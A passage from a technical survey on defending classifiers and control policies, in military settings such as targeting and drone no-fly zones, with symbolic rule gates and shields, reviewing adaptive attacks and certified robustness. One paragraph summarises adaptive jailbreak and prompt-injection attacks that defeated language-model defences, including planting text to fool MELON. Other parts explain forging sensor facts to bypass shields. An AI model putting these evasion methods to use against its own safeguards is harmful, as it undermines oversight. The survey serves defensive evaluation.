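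The effect can be large. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied a network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the input changes. On small colour photographs, it appeared to keep 50 per cent accuracy under attack. When they attacked it using a smoothed gradient, estimated from 20,000 small changes to the input, accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent. A hard rule creates the same kind of jump, although this network was not a symbolic gate.

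Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has stalled:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than a many-step attack such as PGD.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random changes within the budget find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.

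The last two need care when applied to a gate. If all the gate's facts come from the camera image, an attacker with no limit could replace the picture of the lorry with a picture of a real tank. That picture should pass every rule, so if an unlimited attack fails, the attack is faulty. If the gate also reads a radar speed or a stored record that the attacker cannot touch, an unlimited change to the image may fail even when the attack is sound. A study that reports such a result should identify the fact that stopped the attack and explain why an enemy could not forge it.

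### Defences that later attacks broke

Many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Like the consistency gate, these methods try to reject a bad input rather than classify it correctly. All ten failed against attackers with perfect knowledge of the defence. Five made the network no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images. The least effective methods used a second neural network as the detector. One of these caught 98 per cent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker targeted the classifier and the detector together, every attack succeeded, with only about 10 per cent more distortion.

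Another of the ten defences switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the label stayed the same. It detected 60 per cent of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and a tester who stopped there might have reported partial robustness. After Carlini and Wagner rewrote the attack's loss function, 98 per cent of attacks on digits succeeded. They still considered this the best of the ten defences, because on colour photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, although people could not see them.

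Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defences had undergone such tests in 2017, while nearly all had by 2020. They nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. In several cases, a simpler attack on the one component that mattered worked better than a complicated attack on the whole defence.

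The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain forbidden answers, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text given to the model, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario. On a selected subset, they collectively succeeded in all cases, compared with 69 per cent for an automated search.

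None of the twelve was a symbolic gate. They relied on careful prompts, extra training, learned filters, or secrets hidden from the attacker. The closest to a gate was MELON, which runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless substitute. If both runs call the same tool, MELON flags the call as caused by hidden instructions. The comparison resembles a rule, but both of the calls it compares come from the model under attack. By planting text that had different effects in the two runs, attackers succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with that knowledge.

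These results show that a low attack success rate in a defence's first published test is weak evidence that it works, but they do not prove that symbolic gates fail. An attacker cannot shift a written rule with small input changes, as with a learned filter, and must instead forge the facts the rule uses or find an error the rule does not cover. Skilled attackers may also become less scarce. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) now provides a benchmark for measuring whether language models can break published defences on their own.

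### What a convincing experiment reports

Experimenters testing a gate should first state what the attacker knows and which inputs the attacker can alter, whether the camera image, the radar signal, the stored records or all of them. They should then attack the network, the detectors and the gate together, using more than one method. In Gürel and colleagues' road-sign tests, the white-box attacks targeted only the main network, so those results do not show what an attacker with full knowledge of the rules could do. Failed attacks still cannot prove that a defence is secure, because an attack that was not tried might work.

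A gated network should be compared with the same network without its gate, under the strongest attack on the ungated version. Otherwise a better network or a weaker attack could account for any improvement. The backdoor experiments nearly meet this standard, since both models in each pair shared an image network, training data and training method. A fair baseline can also show that a defence does harm. The network that fell to 0.16 per cent accuracy had also received adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it would have been more robust with adversarial training alone.

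Each output in a test then falls into one of four groups:

| | Gate passes the output | Gate blocks the output |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | Correct output used | False block |
| Network wrong | Bypass | Error caught |

A single accuracy figure can hide the differences between these groups. Sheatsley and colleagues report that enforcing their rules restored up to 34 per cent of a classifier's accuracy under attack, but they counted attacked inputs that still broke a rule as correctly classified. Counting them this way is reasonable for a filter that discards suspicious network traffic, but a commander whose system blocks the label "tank" still does not know what the vehicle is.

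Testers should report how often the gate blocks clean inputs as well as how often attacks bypass it, using the same settings for both. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of clean inputs. One detector they tested on colour photographs rejected 40 per cent of clean images when set to catch 70 per cent of attacks, even though the attacker took no steps to avoid detection. For a military system, testers should also report the effect on the mission, such as how many real threats got through while the system waited and how many cases it sent to people who had no time to review them.

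The choice of task matters too. Carlini and Wagner found that methods that made attacks harder on images of digits often did little on colour photographs, so success on digits is weak evidence that a defence will work on radar images of vehicles.

A mathematical guarantee can replace some of this testing. Yang and colleagues first bound how far an attack within a given budget can move each network's output, then calculate how far the combined changes can move the final answer. Such a bound covers every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, and missing gradients cannot distort it. It does not cover larger changes to the input, and it cannot show that the rules describe the world correctly.

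## Checking a classification against known facts

Consistency gates mostly rely on two kinds of rule. A requirement rule states what an object must have, such as "every stop sign is an octagon". It counts against the label "stop" for a rectangular sign. An identification rule states what is enough to recognise an object, such as "every octagonal road sign is a stop sign". It can restore the right label when an attack makes the network miss a real stop sign. Identification rules work well for road signs because several signs have a unique shape. They are harder to write for military vehicles. Tracks, for example, are not enough to identify a tank, because bulldozers also have them.

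The detectors that supply the facts also make mistakes, so the main experiments use weighted rules and look for the answer that best fits the label, the facts and the rules together. Most of these experiments use civilian images, but researchers have also tried error-detection rules on images of military vehicles.

### How KEMLP combines a label with rules

Gürel and colleagues built KEMLP, the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline, to recognise 12 types of German road sign in images of 32 by 32 pixels. A main classifier assigns the whole image to one of the 12 types. Of the 18 other networks, 17 each detect whether the sign has a particular feature, such as an octagonal border, and one recognises digits. Each type of sign has one requirement rule and one identification rule. Half of the types have a unique border, which is enough to identify them. The rest, including three speed limits,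 share borders with other types, so their identification rules use the content, such as the number 50.

Before the feature detectors run, an image-processing algorithm called GrabCut, which is not a neural network, separates the sign from its background. The border detectors then receive only the border, and the content detectors receive only the traced outlines of whatever is inside it. Without this step, a single alteration to the raw image might fool both the main classifier and the 17 yes-or-no detectors, because they share the same basic architecture. Gürel and colleagues show examples in which GrabCut and the outline tracing still worked on images that fooled the main classifier.

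KEMLP combines the outputs in a factor graph, a network of variables in which each rule adds to the score of any answer that satisfies it. For the question "is this a stop sign?", let o be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let s* be the main classifier's answer. The probability of each answer is then

P(o) ∝ exp( b_o + w\*·[o = s\*] + Σᵢ wᵢ·[sᵢ → o] + Σⱼ wⱼ·[o → sⱼ] )

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The sᵢ are the outputs of detectors for identification rules, and the sⱼ are the outputs of detectors for requirement rules. The w terms are weights, and b_o is a starting preference for each answer. Subtracting the score for "no" from the score for "yes" gives the log-odds:

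ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = b + w\*(2s\* − 1) + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

The main classifier adds its weight if it outputs "stop" and subtracts it otherwise. An identifying feature adds its weight when a detector finds it, and a required feature subtracts its weight when a detector does not find it.

Suppose, with invented weights, that b is 0, the classifier's weight is 2, the identification rule's is 2.5 and the requirement rule's is 3. KEMLP has a separate octagon detector for each rule, and in these cases the two detectors agree:

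| Image | Classifier | Octagon detectors | Log-odds | P(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | Stop | Yes | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 99% |
| Stop sign, attack fools the classifier | Not stop | Yes | −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Speed limit, attack fools the classifier | Stop | No | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% |
| Speed limit, attack fools classifier and detectors | Stop | Yes | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 99% |
| Stop sign with snow on its border | Stop | No | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% |

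The rules correct the classification in both attacks that target only the classifier. They do nothing against the attack that also fools the detectors, because the calculation then receives the same inputs as for a real stop sign. The rules also wrongly block the snow-covered stop sign, because it produces the same inputs as the attacked speed limit sign. No choice of weights could separate these two cases, so doing so would require another detector, such as one that reads the word "STOP".

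Of the two octagon detectors, Gürel and colleagues trained the identification detector to avoid false detections, even if it missed some real octagons. They trained the requirement detector to avoid missing octagons, even if it reported some that were not there.

KEMLP learns its weights from examples. In theory, a detector with the same error rates on clean and attacked images should have a weight of at least ln[α(1 − ε)/((1 − α)ε)], where α is again its chance of triggering its rule when it should and ε its chance of triggering it when it should not. The minimum is 2.8 when α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, but only 0.8 when α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4. The main classifier was almost always right on clean images, so training on those alone would have led KEMLP to ignore the rules. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped the classifier's output at random in a chosen share of the training examples. That share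 is in effect a guess about how often an enemy will attack.

### What the rules added on road signs

The table gives KEMLP's accuracy, in per cent, with an ordinary main classifier and with one adversarially trained at a budget of 8/255. In the white-box attacks, the attacker had the main classifier's weights. In the black-box attacks, the attacker trained a substitute for either the classifier or the whole pipeline.

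| Test | Ordinary, no rules | Ordinary, with rules | Adversarially trained, no rules | Adversarially trained, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.4 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| White-box PGD, 8/255 | 43.1 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.6 |
| White-box PGD, 32/255 | 3.6 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Black-box PGD, 8/255, substitute classifier | 68.0 | 79.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Black-box PGD, 8/255, substitute pipeline | 60.5 | 76.2 | 87.1 | 89.4 |
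| White-box artificial fog, stronger setting | 34.2 | 62.8 | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| White-box stretching and bending, stronger setting | 24.3 | 52.4 | 24.5 | 49.3 |
| Stickers on 40 stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 90.0 |

Under the white-box attack at 8/255, rules alone and adversarial training alone each reached 71.8 per cent accuracy. The rules lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas adversarial training lowered it by nearly six. Using both worked better than either alone. The rules also helped against kinds of change that adversarial training had not covered, such as fog and distortion. This is encouraging for radar recognition, where an attacker may also distort the image instead of changing its brightness, but the tests used road signs and cannot show that the same rules would work for radar.

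The gains were smaller in the black-box tests. For the adversarially trained classifier in the table, the rules added only one or two points at 8/255. In black-box attacks at 32/255 on classifiers trained with larger budgets, the rules reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points. In non-adversarial fog, they raised the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 76.2 to 78.1 per cent.

The sticker test is the closest to a physical attack, but it used only 40 images, so each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Gürel and colleagues added the stickers digitally, so the test did not vary distance or viewing angle. A classifier trained on images with attack patches recognised 36 of the 40 signs without the rules and all 40 with them.

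The results also depend on the share of flipped training outputs. Gürel and colleagues tried 11 settings and reported the best for each group of attacks: 80 per cent for the white-box digital attacks, 40 per cent for stickers and 20 per cent for the black-box attacks. A defender would have to choose a setting before knowing which attack was coming. They report that KEMLP still consistently outperformed the classifiers without rules when the share was fixed at 50 per cent. The effect of each setting on clean accuracy is unclear, because the paper lists identical figures for 20 and 80 per cent.

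A larger doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. GrabCut has no usable gradient, so Gürel and colleagues could not run PGD through the whole pipeline, and their white-box attacks ignored the feature detectors. For the substitute-pipeline attack, they trained an ordinary network to imitate KEMLP's answers and attacked that network. KEMLP with an ordinary main classifier had 76.2 per cent accuracy under this attack at 8/255, compared with 71.8 per cent under the white-box attack on the main classifier alone. The substitute evidently did not reproduce the detectors' weaknesses well. An adaptive attack could use a smooth approximation of GrabCut, as Athalye and colleagues did for other steps without gradients, to target the classifier and detectors together.

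### From detector limits to a certificate

A certificate is a guarantee that covers every attack within a budget. To calculate one, Yang and colleagues start with the individual detectors and use randomised smoothing. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and average a detector's outputs. A small change to the image can then move the average only a limited distance. If the average is g and the attacker changes the image by at most C, the new average must lie between

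Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The budget C limits the total size of the change, measured by the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values), whereas ε limits the change to each pixel.

Suppose a system is classifying a lorry. Its smoothed tank detector and turret detector each give a probability of 0.10, and the attacker's budget is 1.5σ. By the formula, an attack could raise each probability to as much as 0.586. Because this exceeds 0.5, the tank detector alone has no certificate.

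The next step adds the rule "every tank has a turret". In a Markov logic network, the kind of factor graph that Yang and colleagues mainly use, each rule has a weight. If this rule has a weight of 3, a combination that breaks it counts only e⁻³, or about 0.05, as much as it otherwise would. With p for the tank detector's probability and q for the turret detector's, the final probability is

P(tank) = p(q + 0.05(1 − q)) / [p(q + 0.05(1 − q)) + 1 − p]

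This rises with both p and q, so the worst case is 46 per cent, when both are 0.586. That is below half, so no attack within the budget can make the system output "tank", even one that affects both detectors. If the attack could not affect the turret detector, the worst case would be 17 per cent.

With more detectors and overlapping rules, the worst case becomes much harder to find. Twenty-five yes-or-no facts have over 33 million possible combinations. Yang and colleagues proved that checking such a certificate is #P-hard in general, which means it has no known fast general solution. To simplify the problem, they write the final probability as the total weight of the combinations in which the answer is yes, divided by the total weight of all combinations. Their algorithm bounds the numerator and denominator separately, using adjustable terms to keep the result from becoming too loose. It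 still has to calculate both totals exactly, which is practical only for small or conveniently structured sets of rules. For one simpler structure, a Bayesian network shaped like a binary tree, they obtain the exact limits.

They tested the method on photographs of 18 kinds of monkey, ape and lemur. Twenty-five detectors covered the 18 kinds and seven broader groups, such as great apes. The rules stated which groups contained which animals and which groups could not overlap. The rules raised clean accuracy only slightly, from 93.7 to 94.4 per cent with noise of σ = 0.50, but they made a large difference to certified accuracy, the share of answers that were correct and that no attack within the budget could change:

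| Detectors attacked | Budget 0.5, no rules | Budget 0.5, with rules | Budget 1.0, no rules | Budget 1.0, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.6% | 82.9% | 16.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 47.5% | 74.1% | 16.2% | 52.9% |
| 30% | 47.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% | 43.5% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 55.8% | 15.8% | 26.2% |

The advantage shrinks as the attack reaches more detectors, and the table covers attacks on at most half of them. Yang and colleagues chose the attacked detectors at random and assumed that the rest were untouched. But all the detectors receive the same photograph, so an attacker who alters it changes the input to every one. The assumption might be reasonable if the detectors used separate sensors. To rule out a shared failure, the certificates would need to cover an attack on all 25.

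A certificate also guarantees only that an answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. With a tenth of the detectors attacked and a budget of 0.5, the system with rules had a certificate for 94.5 per cent of its answers, but only 82.9 per cent were both certified and correct. Nearly 12 per cent were wrong answers that no attack within the budget could change. The rules had made both right and wrong answers more stable. Without them, every certified answer was correct.

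Some errors broke no rule. If an attack completely fooled the gorilla detector, the rules could still show that the animal was a great ape, but not whether it was a gorilla, an orangutan or a chimpanzee.

Yang and colleagues did consider attacks on every detector in a second task, extracting share prices from news articles. Three language networks extracted the price, the percentage change and whether the share had risen or fallen. The rules required these results to agree arithmetically, so a price that rose from 100 to 105 dollars had to match a reported rise of 5 per cent. When an attacker could lower each network's confidence in its preferred answer by up to 0.5, certified accuracy was 100 per cent with the rules and 94.7 per cent without. At 0.9, the figures were 58.8 and 38.4 per cent. The test changed the confidence scores directly, so it shows how well the rules compensate for errors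 but not how easily an attacker could cause those errors by altering the text.

In this task, the networks without rules had a clean accuracy of 91.3 per cent but a certified accuracy of 99.7 per cent for changes of up to 0.1. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same examples, so the two figures must come from different examples or measures.

### CARE and the cost of inference

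Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, tried to make this approach practical for much larger rule bases. Their system for recognising 50 kinds of animal has 163 possible facts and 1,590 rules, such as "every raccoon is furry". Exact inference would be far too slow, so they trained a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information along the links of a graph, to approximate the result of the Markov logic network. The links follow the rules, so the computation needed for inference grows in proportion to the number of links instead of exponentially.

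The drawback of this saving is that a neural network produces the answer at run time, and although the rules shape its structure and training, nothing guarantees that each answer follows them. Training also rewards the network for matching the correct labels, so it may learn patterns that are not in the rule base. CARE is therefore closer to a learned filter than to a gate whose rules an engineer could inspect and rely on.

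Yang and colleagues derive their certificate by passing limits on each detector through the rules, while Zhang and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the whole pipeline. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, run every detector and the reasoning network, and repeat this many times. If the most common answer appears in a share p of the runs, no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed system's answer. With σ = 1 and p = 0.98, the limit is 2.05. Because this certificate treats the pipeline as a single classifier, it also covers attacks that affect every detector at once.

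The value of p is an estimate, so Zhang and colleagues state each certificate with 99.9 per cent confidence. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each animal image and 100,000 for each example in the other tasks. A drone that has to identify a vehicle in a second or two probably could not process that many. Fewer copies would still give an answer, but with a smaller certified budget.

The benefit varied greatly between tasks. In this table, the figures without rules are the best from several methods that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison:

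| Task | Budget | Certified accuracy, no rules | Certified accuracy, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in photographs | ℓ2 change of 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Images of five-letter words | ℓ2 change of 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs | ℓ2 change of 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 of 3,514 features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The known facts are unusually helpful in the word task, which has only 50 possible words. Any three letters identify each word, so the system can recover from errors in the other two. The animals' 85 attributes also give it many chances to notice a mistake. With noise of σ = 1 and a budget of 2.0, an ordinary smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 22.8 per cent. Adding ten randomly chosen attribute detectors raised this to 29.2 per cent, 50 raised it to 49.0 per cent, and the full set raised it to 61.0 per cent. Adding more classifiers of the same kind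 had little effect. In a separate test with σ = 0.5 and a budget of 1.0, going from three networks to 30 raised certified accuracy from 46.4 to 48.2 per cent.

The dataset assigns the animal attributes to each species, so every photograph of a fox has the label "has a tail", even if the tail is out of view. A tail detector may therefore learn a reasoning shortcut, recognising foxes and other tailed animals by their faces. The rules could still correct some errors, because each detector groups the animals differently, but the detectors might not be checking the features they are named after.

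On road signs, CARE's rules added only about one point to certified accuracy, whereas KEMLP gained nearly 29 points under its white-box attack at 8/255. The two figures measure different things, and CARE's comparison methods were already strong. But CARE's certificate covers attacks on every detector, while KEMLP's attacker targeted only the main classifier. One would expect CARE's gain to be much smaller if many of KEMLP's detectors would also fail under a direct attack.

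The PDF result needs a similar correction. Zhang and colleagues highlight an improvement from 22.6 per cent for a group of classifiers to 54.5 per cent. However, a single network trained both to spot malicious files and to recognise the features named in the rules reached 53.8 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on those features, with the rules adding less than one point.

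The researchers also tested whether the reasoning network was necessary by replacing it with a simple linear classifier that received the same detector outputs. The linear classifier's certified accuracy on animals at a budget of 2.0 was at most 36.4 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for CARE. This suggests that the extra detectors alone do not explain the gain. However, the published figures for one version of the linear classifier are identical, at every noise level and budget, to those for the network trained on several tasks. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one set of figures may be a copying error.

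Certified budgets are small compared with those in most attack experiments. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If those values run from 0 to 1 and an attack changes every one by 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 12. CARE's certificate at 2.0 covers changes up to about a sixth of that size. It gives no guarantee against a large painted patch or a change to the target's shape.

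### When the attack reaches the detectors

Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary attacks, and in their word experiment CARE's accuracy depended heavily on which networks were attacked. They first used PGD at 8/255 to attack only the network that read the whole word. With noise of σ = 0.12, CARE still identified 81.2 per cent of the words, while no method without rules exceeded 2.6 per cent. When they changed the attack to mislead the word network and the letter networks together, CARE's accuracy fell to at most 44.2 per cent. With noise of σ = 0.25, it fell from 79.4 to at most 55.4 per cent.

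The rules still helped under the combined attack. With σ = 0.12, the best word network without rules scored 15.8 per cent, just over a third of CARE's accuracy. But the experiment suggests that attacking only the main classifier makes rule-based defences look much stronger than they are. Even the combined attack was not fully adaptive, because it increased the networks' average error but was not designed to make their errors agree. A stronger attack would choose another word from the list of 50 and push the word network and all the letter networks towards it, so that the false facts supported the false label.

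On the animal images, Zhang and colleagues found that attacking one of 12 detectors generally misled only a few of the others. In one example, an attack made the main classifier label a dolphin as a panda and caused some detectors to falsely report spots and paws. Other detectors still reported flippers, tough skin and swimming, and the rules restored the label "dolphin". This is good evidence that fooling one network does not automatically fool the rest, but weaker evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who sets out to fool several.

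A 2025 theoretical analysis reached a related conclusion about neural probabilistic circuits, which use a network to recognise attributes and a probabilistic model to infer the label from them. It proved that the robustness of these systems depends on the attribute network and not on the probabilistic model. Even a sound probabilistic model can infer the wrong label from false attributes. These systems have no separate main classifier, so the result does not rule out a benefit from comparing a label with independently detected facts. It does mean that a defender with limited resources should usually start by making the detectors more robust.

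*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies certificates to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set is chosen to include the right label at a fixed rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. COLEP calculates how far an attack could reduce that rate after the detector outputs have passed through the rules. It uses probabilistic circuits, which give exact probabilities in time proportional to the circuit's size, although a complicated rule base can require a very large circuit. For a targeting system, a set such as "tank or self-propelled howitzer" would give an analyst a clearer reason to look again than a single label with a lower score.

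Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, showed that exact verification of such systems is intractable in general. They developed an approximate method and used it to verify a safety property in a driving task. Like the bounds that Yang and colleagues calculate, this approximation can fail to certify a system that is robust.

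### Rules that apply only during training

NeuroShield, a road-sign system published in January 2026, uses its rules only during training, to penalise predictions that conflict with a sign's shape or colour. It does not apply them at run time, which saves computation but means it is not a gate. Its results show whether training a model on rules can replace checking its predictions against them.

Training on the rules alone did not help. Under PGD at 8/255, the network scored 19.9 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for an undefended one. With both the rules and adversarial training, it scored 56.0 per cent, compared with 38.65 per cent for adversarial training alone, an apparent gain of more than 17 points.

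That gain is doubtful, because the network that received only adversarial training scored 4.5 per cent on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy. For this network it was more than eight times as high, which points to a fault in the training or the test. Without a reliable baseline, the experiment cannot show how much of the 56.0 per cent came from the rules.

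### Checking an object against its surroundings

A consistency check can also compare an object with the rest of the scene. A boat in the middle of a road is suspicious even if the picture of the boat is perfect. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a separate network for each class of object to learn what normally surrounds it. If an attack changed an object's label, the surroundings no longer matched what the new label's network had learned, and the system raised an alarm. In most tests on two collections of everyday photographs, the area under the detection curve was above 0.95, where 1 means perfect separation of attacked objects from clean ones and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

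The networks learned these relationships from photographs, so the method is a learned filter, not a symbolic gate. A gate could use similar knowledge in written form, such as "ships are on water". Both assume that the attacker changes one object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, as evidence against the false label.

Cai and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*. Their attack looks for a set of false labels that would make sense together, then alters the image to produce the whole set. It estimates in advance which plan is most likely to work, so it does not need to query the target system. It evaded context checks much more often than attacks that ignored the surrounding objects. The attack in *ADC* had already fooled both an object detector and a check on the object's surroundings with one alteration.

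The equivalent attack on a military system would be to relabel a whole convoy instead of one vehicle. A tank among fuel lorries might look out of place, but a column of tanks would not. The check still makes an attack harder, because changing every vehicle takes more effort than changing one. It offers much better protection when some of the surrounding facts come from outside the image, such as from a map showing where the water is.

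## Limiting the actions a learned policy may take

A wrong label does no harm until someone or something acts on it, so a defender can also apply rules to the actions a system proposes. An action gate checks whether a proposed action is acceptable in the current situation, not whether a vehicle is really a tank. Armed forces already have many written rules of this kind, such as no-fly zones and minimum distances from protected buildings.

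### Lists, masks and shields

The simplest action gate is a fixed list of forbidden actions. A surveillance drone's software might refuse every command to release a weapon, much as some gates deny a language model certain tools. The list does not depend on the situation, so an enemy cannot change what is forbidden by deceiving a sensor. For the same reason, the list cannot allow an action over open sea and forbid it over a town.

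An action mask can make that distinction because its rules use the current state. The mask therefore depends on accurate observations of that state. In Dabholkar and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, false observations misled a planner that had an action mask.

Many masks look only one step ahead, which is not enough for a machine that takes time to stop. Suppose a drone is flying along a row of cells towards a no-fly cell that is d cells ahead. Its speed v is between 0 and 3 cells per step. At each step the policy brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and the drone then moves forward by its new speed. If it is moving, a gust may carry it one cell further. With d = 6 and v = 2, the choices are:

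| Action | New speed | Cells moved | New distance | Can it still avoid the no-fly cell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 or 2 | 5 or 4 | Yes |
| Hold | 2 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 3 | Yes |
| Accelerate | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 2 | No |

A one-step mask allows all three actions because none takes the drone into the no-fly cell on this step. But if the drone accelerates, it will be two or three cells from the no-fly cell at a speed of 3. Even if it then brakes at once, it will cover at least two cells on the next step and one more on the step after, so it will enter the no-fly cell in still air. A shield prevents this by blocking the acceleration.

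### The safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by solving a game between the system, which chooses the actions, and the environment, which chooses everything else (in this example, the gusts). The system wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region W is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

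To find W for the drone, start with every combination of speed and distance outside the no-fly cell. Then delete each state in which every action could lead, with an unlucky gust, into the no-fly cell or a deleted state. The first pass deletes distances of up to 2 at speed 2 and up to 3 at speed 3. The second deletes distances of 4 and 5 at speed 3, because braking there could leave the drone in a state that the first pass removed. A third pass changes nothing. The winning region therefore contains:

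- any distance of at least 1 at speed 0 or 1
- any distance of at least 3 at speed 2
- any distance of at least 6 at speed 3.

The shield's rule is then short:

allowed(s) = { a : every state that can follow action a in state s lies in W }

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the controller could not close it again in time to prevent an overflow. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, according to the model, the environment could then force a violation.

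A designer can place the shield before or after the policy. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, acting as a mask that takes future steps into account. In post-posed shielding, the policy chooses freely and the shield overrides unsafe choices. Post-posed shielding suits a policy that has already been trained, because the policy needs no information about the shield. The policy can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield picks a safe action itself.

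### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires a correct model, a correctly observed state and a fallback action that always exists. The model can be crude, but must include everything the environment might do. If a gust could push the drone two extra cells instead of one, a drone at speed 2 and distance 3 could follow the shield's recommendation to brake and still enter the no-fly cell. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction treats any event outside the model as a win for the system. This makes the game solvable, but it also means the guarantee no longer holds once such an event occurs.

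In the basic design, the other two conditions guarantee that the shield always has a fallback action if the system starts inside W, because every state in W has at least one action that keeps the system there. The guarantee does not apply to a drone that starts outside W or that an unmodelled gust pushes out of it.

An enemy's most direct attack is to falsify the observed state. Suppose the drone is 4 cells from the no-fly cell at speed 2, but a false navigation signal makes the distance appear to be 6. At the true distance the shield would allow only braking, but at the reported distance it also allows the drone to hold its speed. If the policy does so and a gust comes, the drone moves 3 cells and is then 1 cell away at speed 2. The shield now permits only braking, but a braking drone still moves forward at least 1 cell, so it enters the no-fly cell even though the shield has applied its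 rule correctly at every step.

### When the state is uncertain

One remedy is to allow an action only if it is safe in every state the system might be in. If the drone's reported distance can be wrong by up to two cells, a report of 6 means a true distance between 4 and 8. At speed 2, braking is safe across that whole range but holding is not, so the shield would have prevented the mistake above. The drawback is that the shield can end up blocking every action, which researchers call being stuck. This happens at a report of 4, because the true distance could be 2, where no action is certain to be safe.

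*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields of this kind for agents that see only part of their surroundings. A state estimator keeps a set of all the states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if every set that could follow lies in a winning region. The estimator needs to know only which events are possible, not how likely they are. For rules that only forbid bad states, the model may include events that never happen, as long as it includes every event that can.

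The researchers tested the shields on six simulated grid tasks, including one in which a robot with limited vision must evade a faster one. With one learning method, an agent without a shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and kept breaking it after training, while the shielded agent never broke it. When the researchers trained an agent with the shield and then abruptly removed it, violations returned, with 1,867 during learning. Phasing the shield out reduced this to 27. A policy trained with a shield therefore still needs the shield during use if the rule must always hold.

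These tests involved limited observations, not forged ones. The estimator uses the model to rule out any state that could not have produced the latest observation. If the drone's model limits position errors to two cells and an enemy shifts the reading by three, the estimator can discard the true position and keep only false ones. Reasoning about every remaining possibility then gives no protection.

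Requiring an action to be safe in every possible state can also be too strict, because it gives a one-in-a-million state the same weight as a likely one. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction, the method behind COLEP, to select a set of likely states. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In a simulation of an aircraft following a taxiway's centre line, this generally reduced crashes compared with a shield that relied on a single estimate of the state. Raising the required probability that the set contains the true state made the sets larger and left the agent stuck more often. The calibration also assumes that images encountered in service are statistically similar to the calibration images, which may not be true of an attacker's images.

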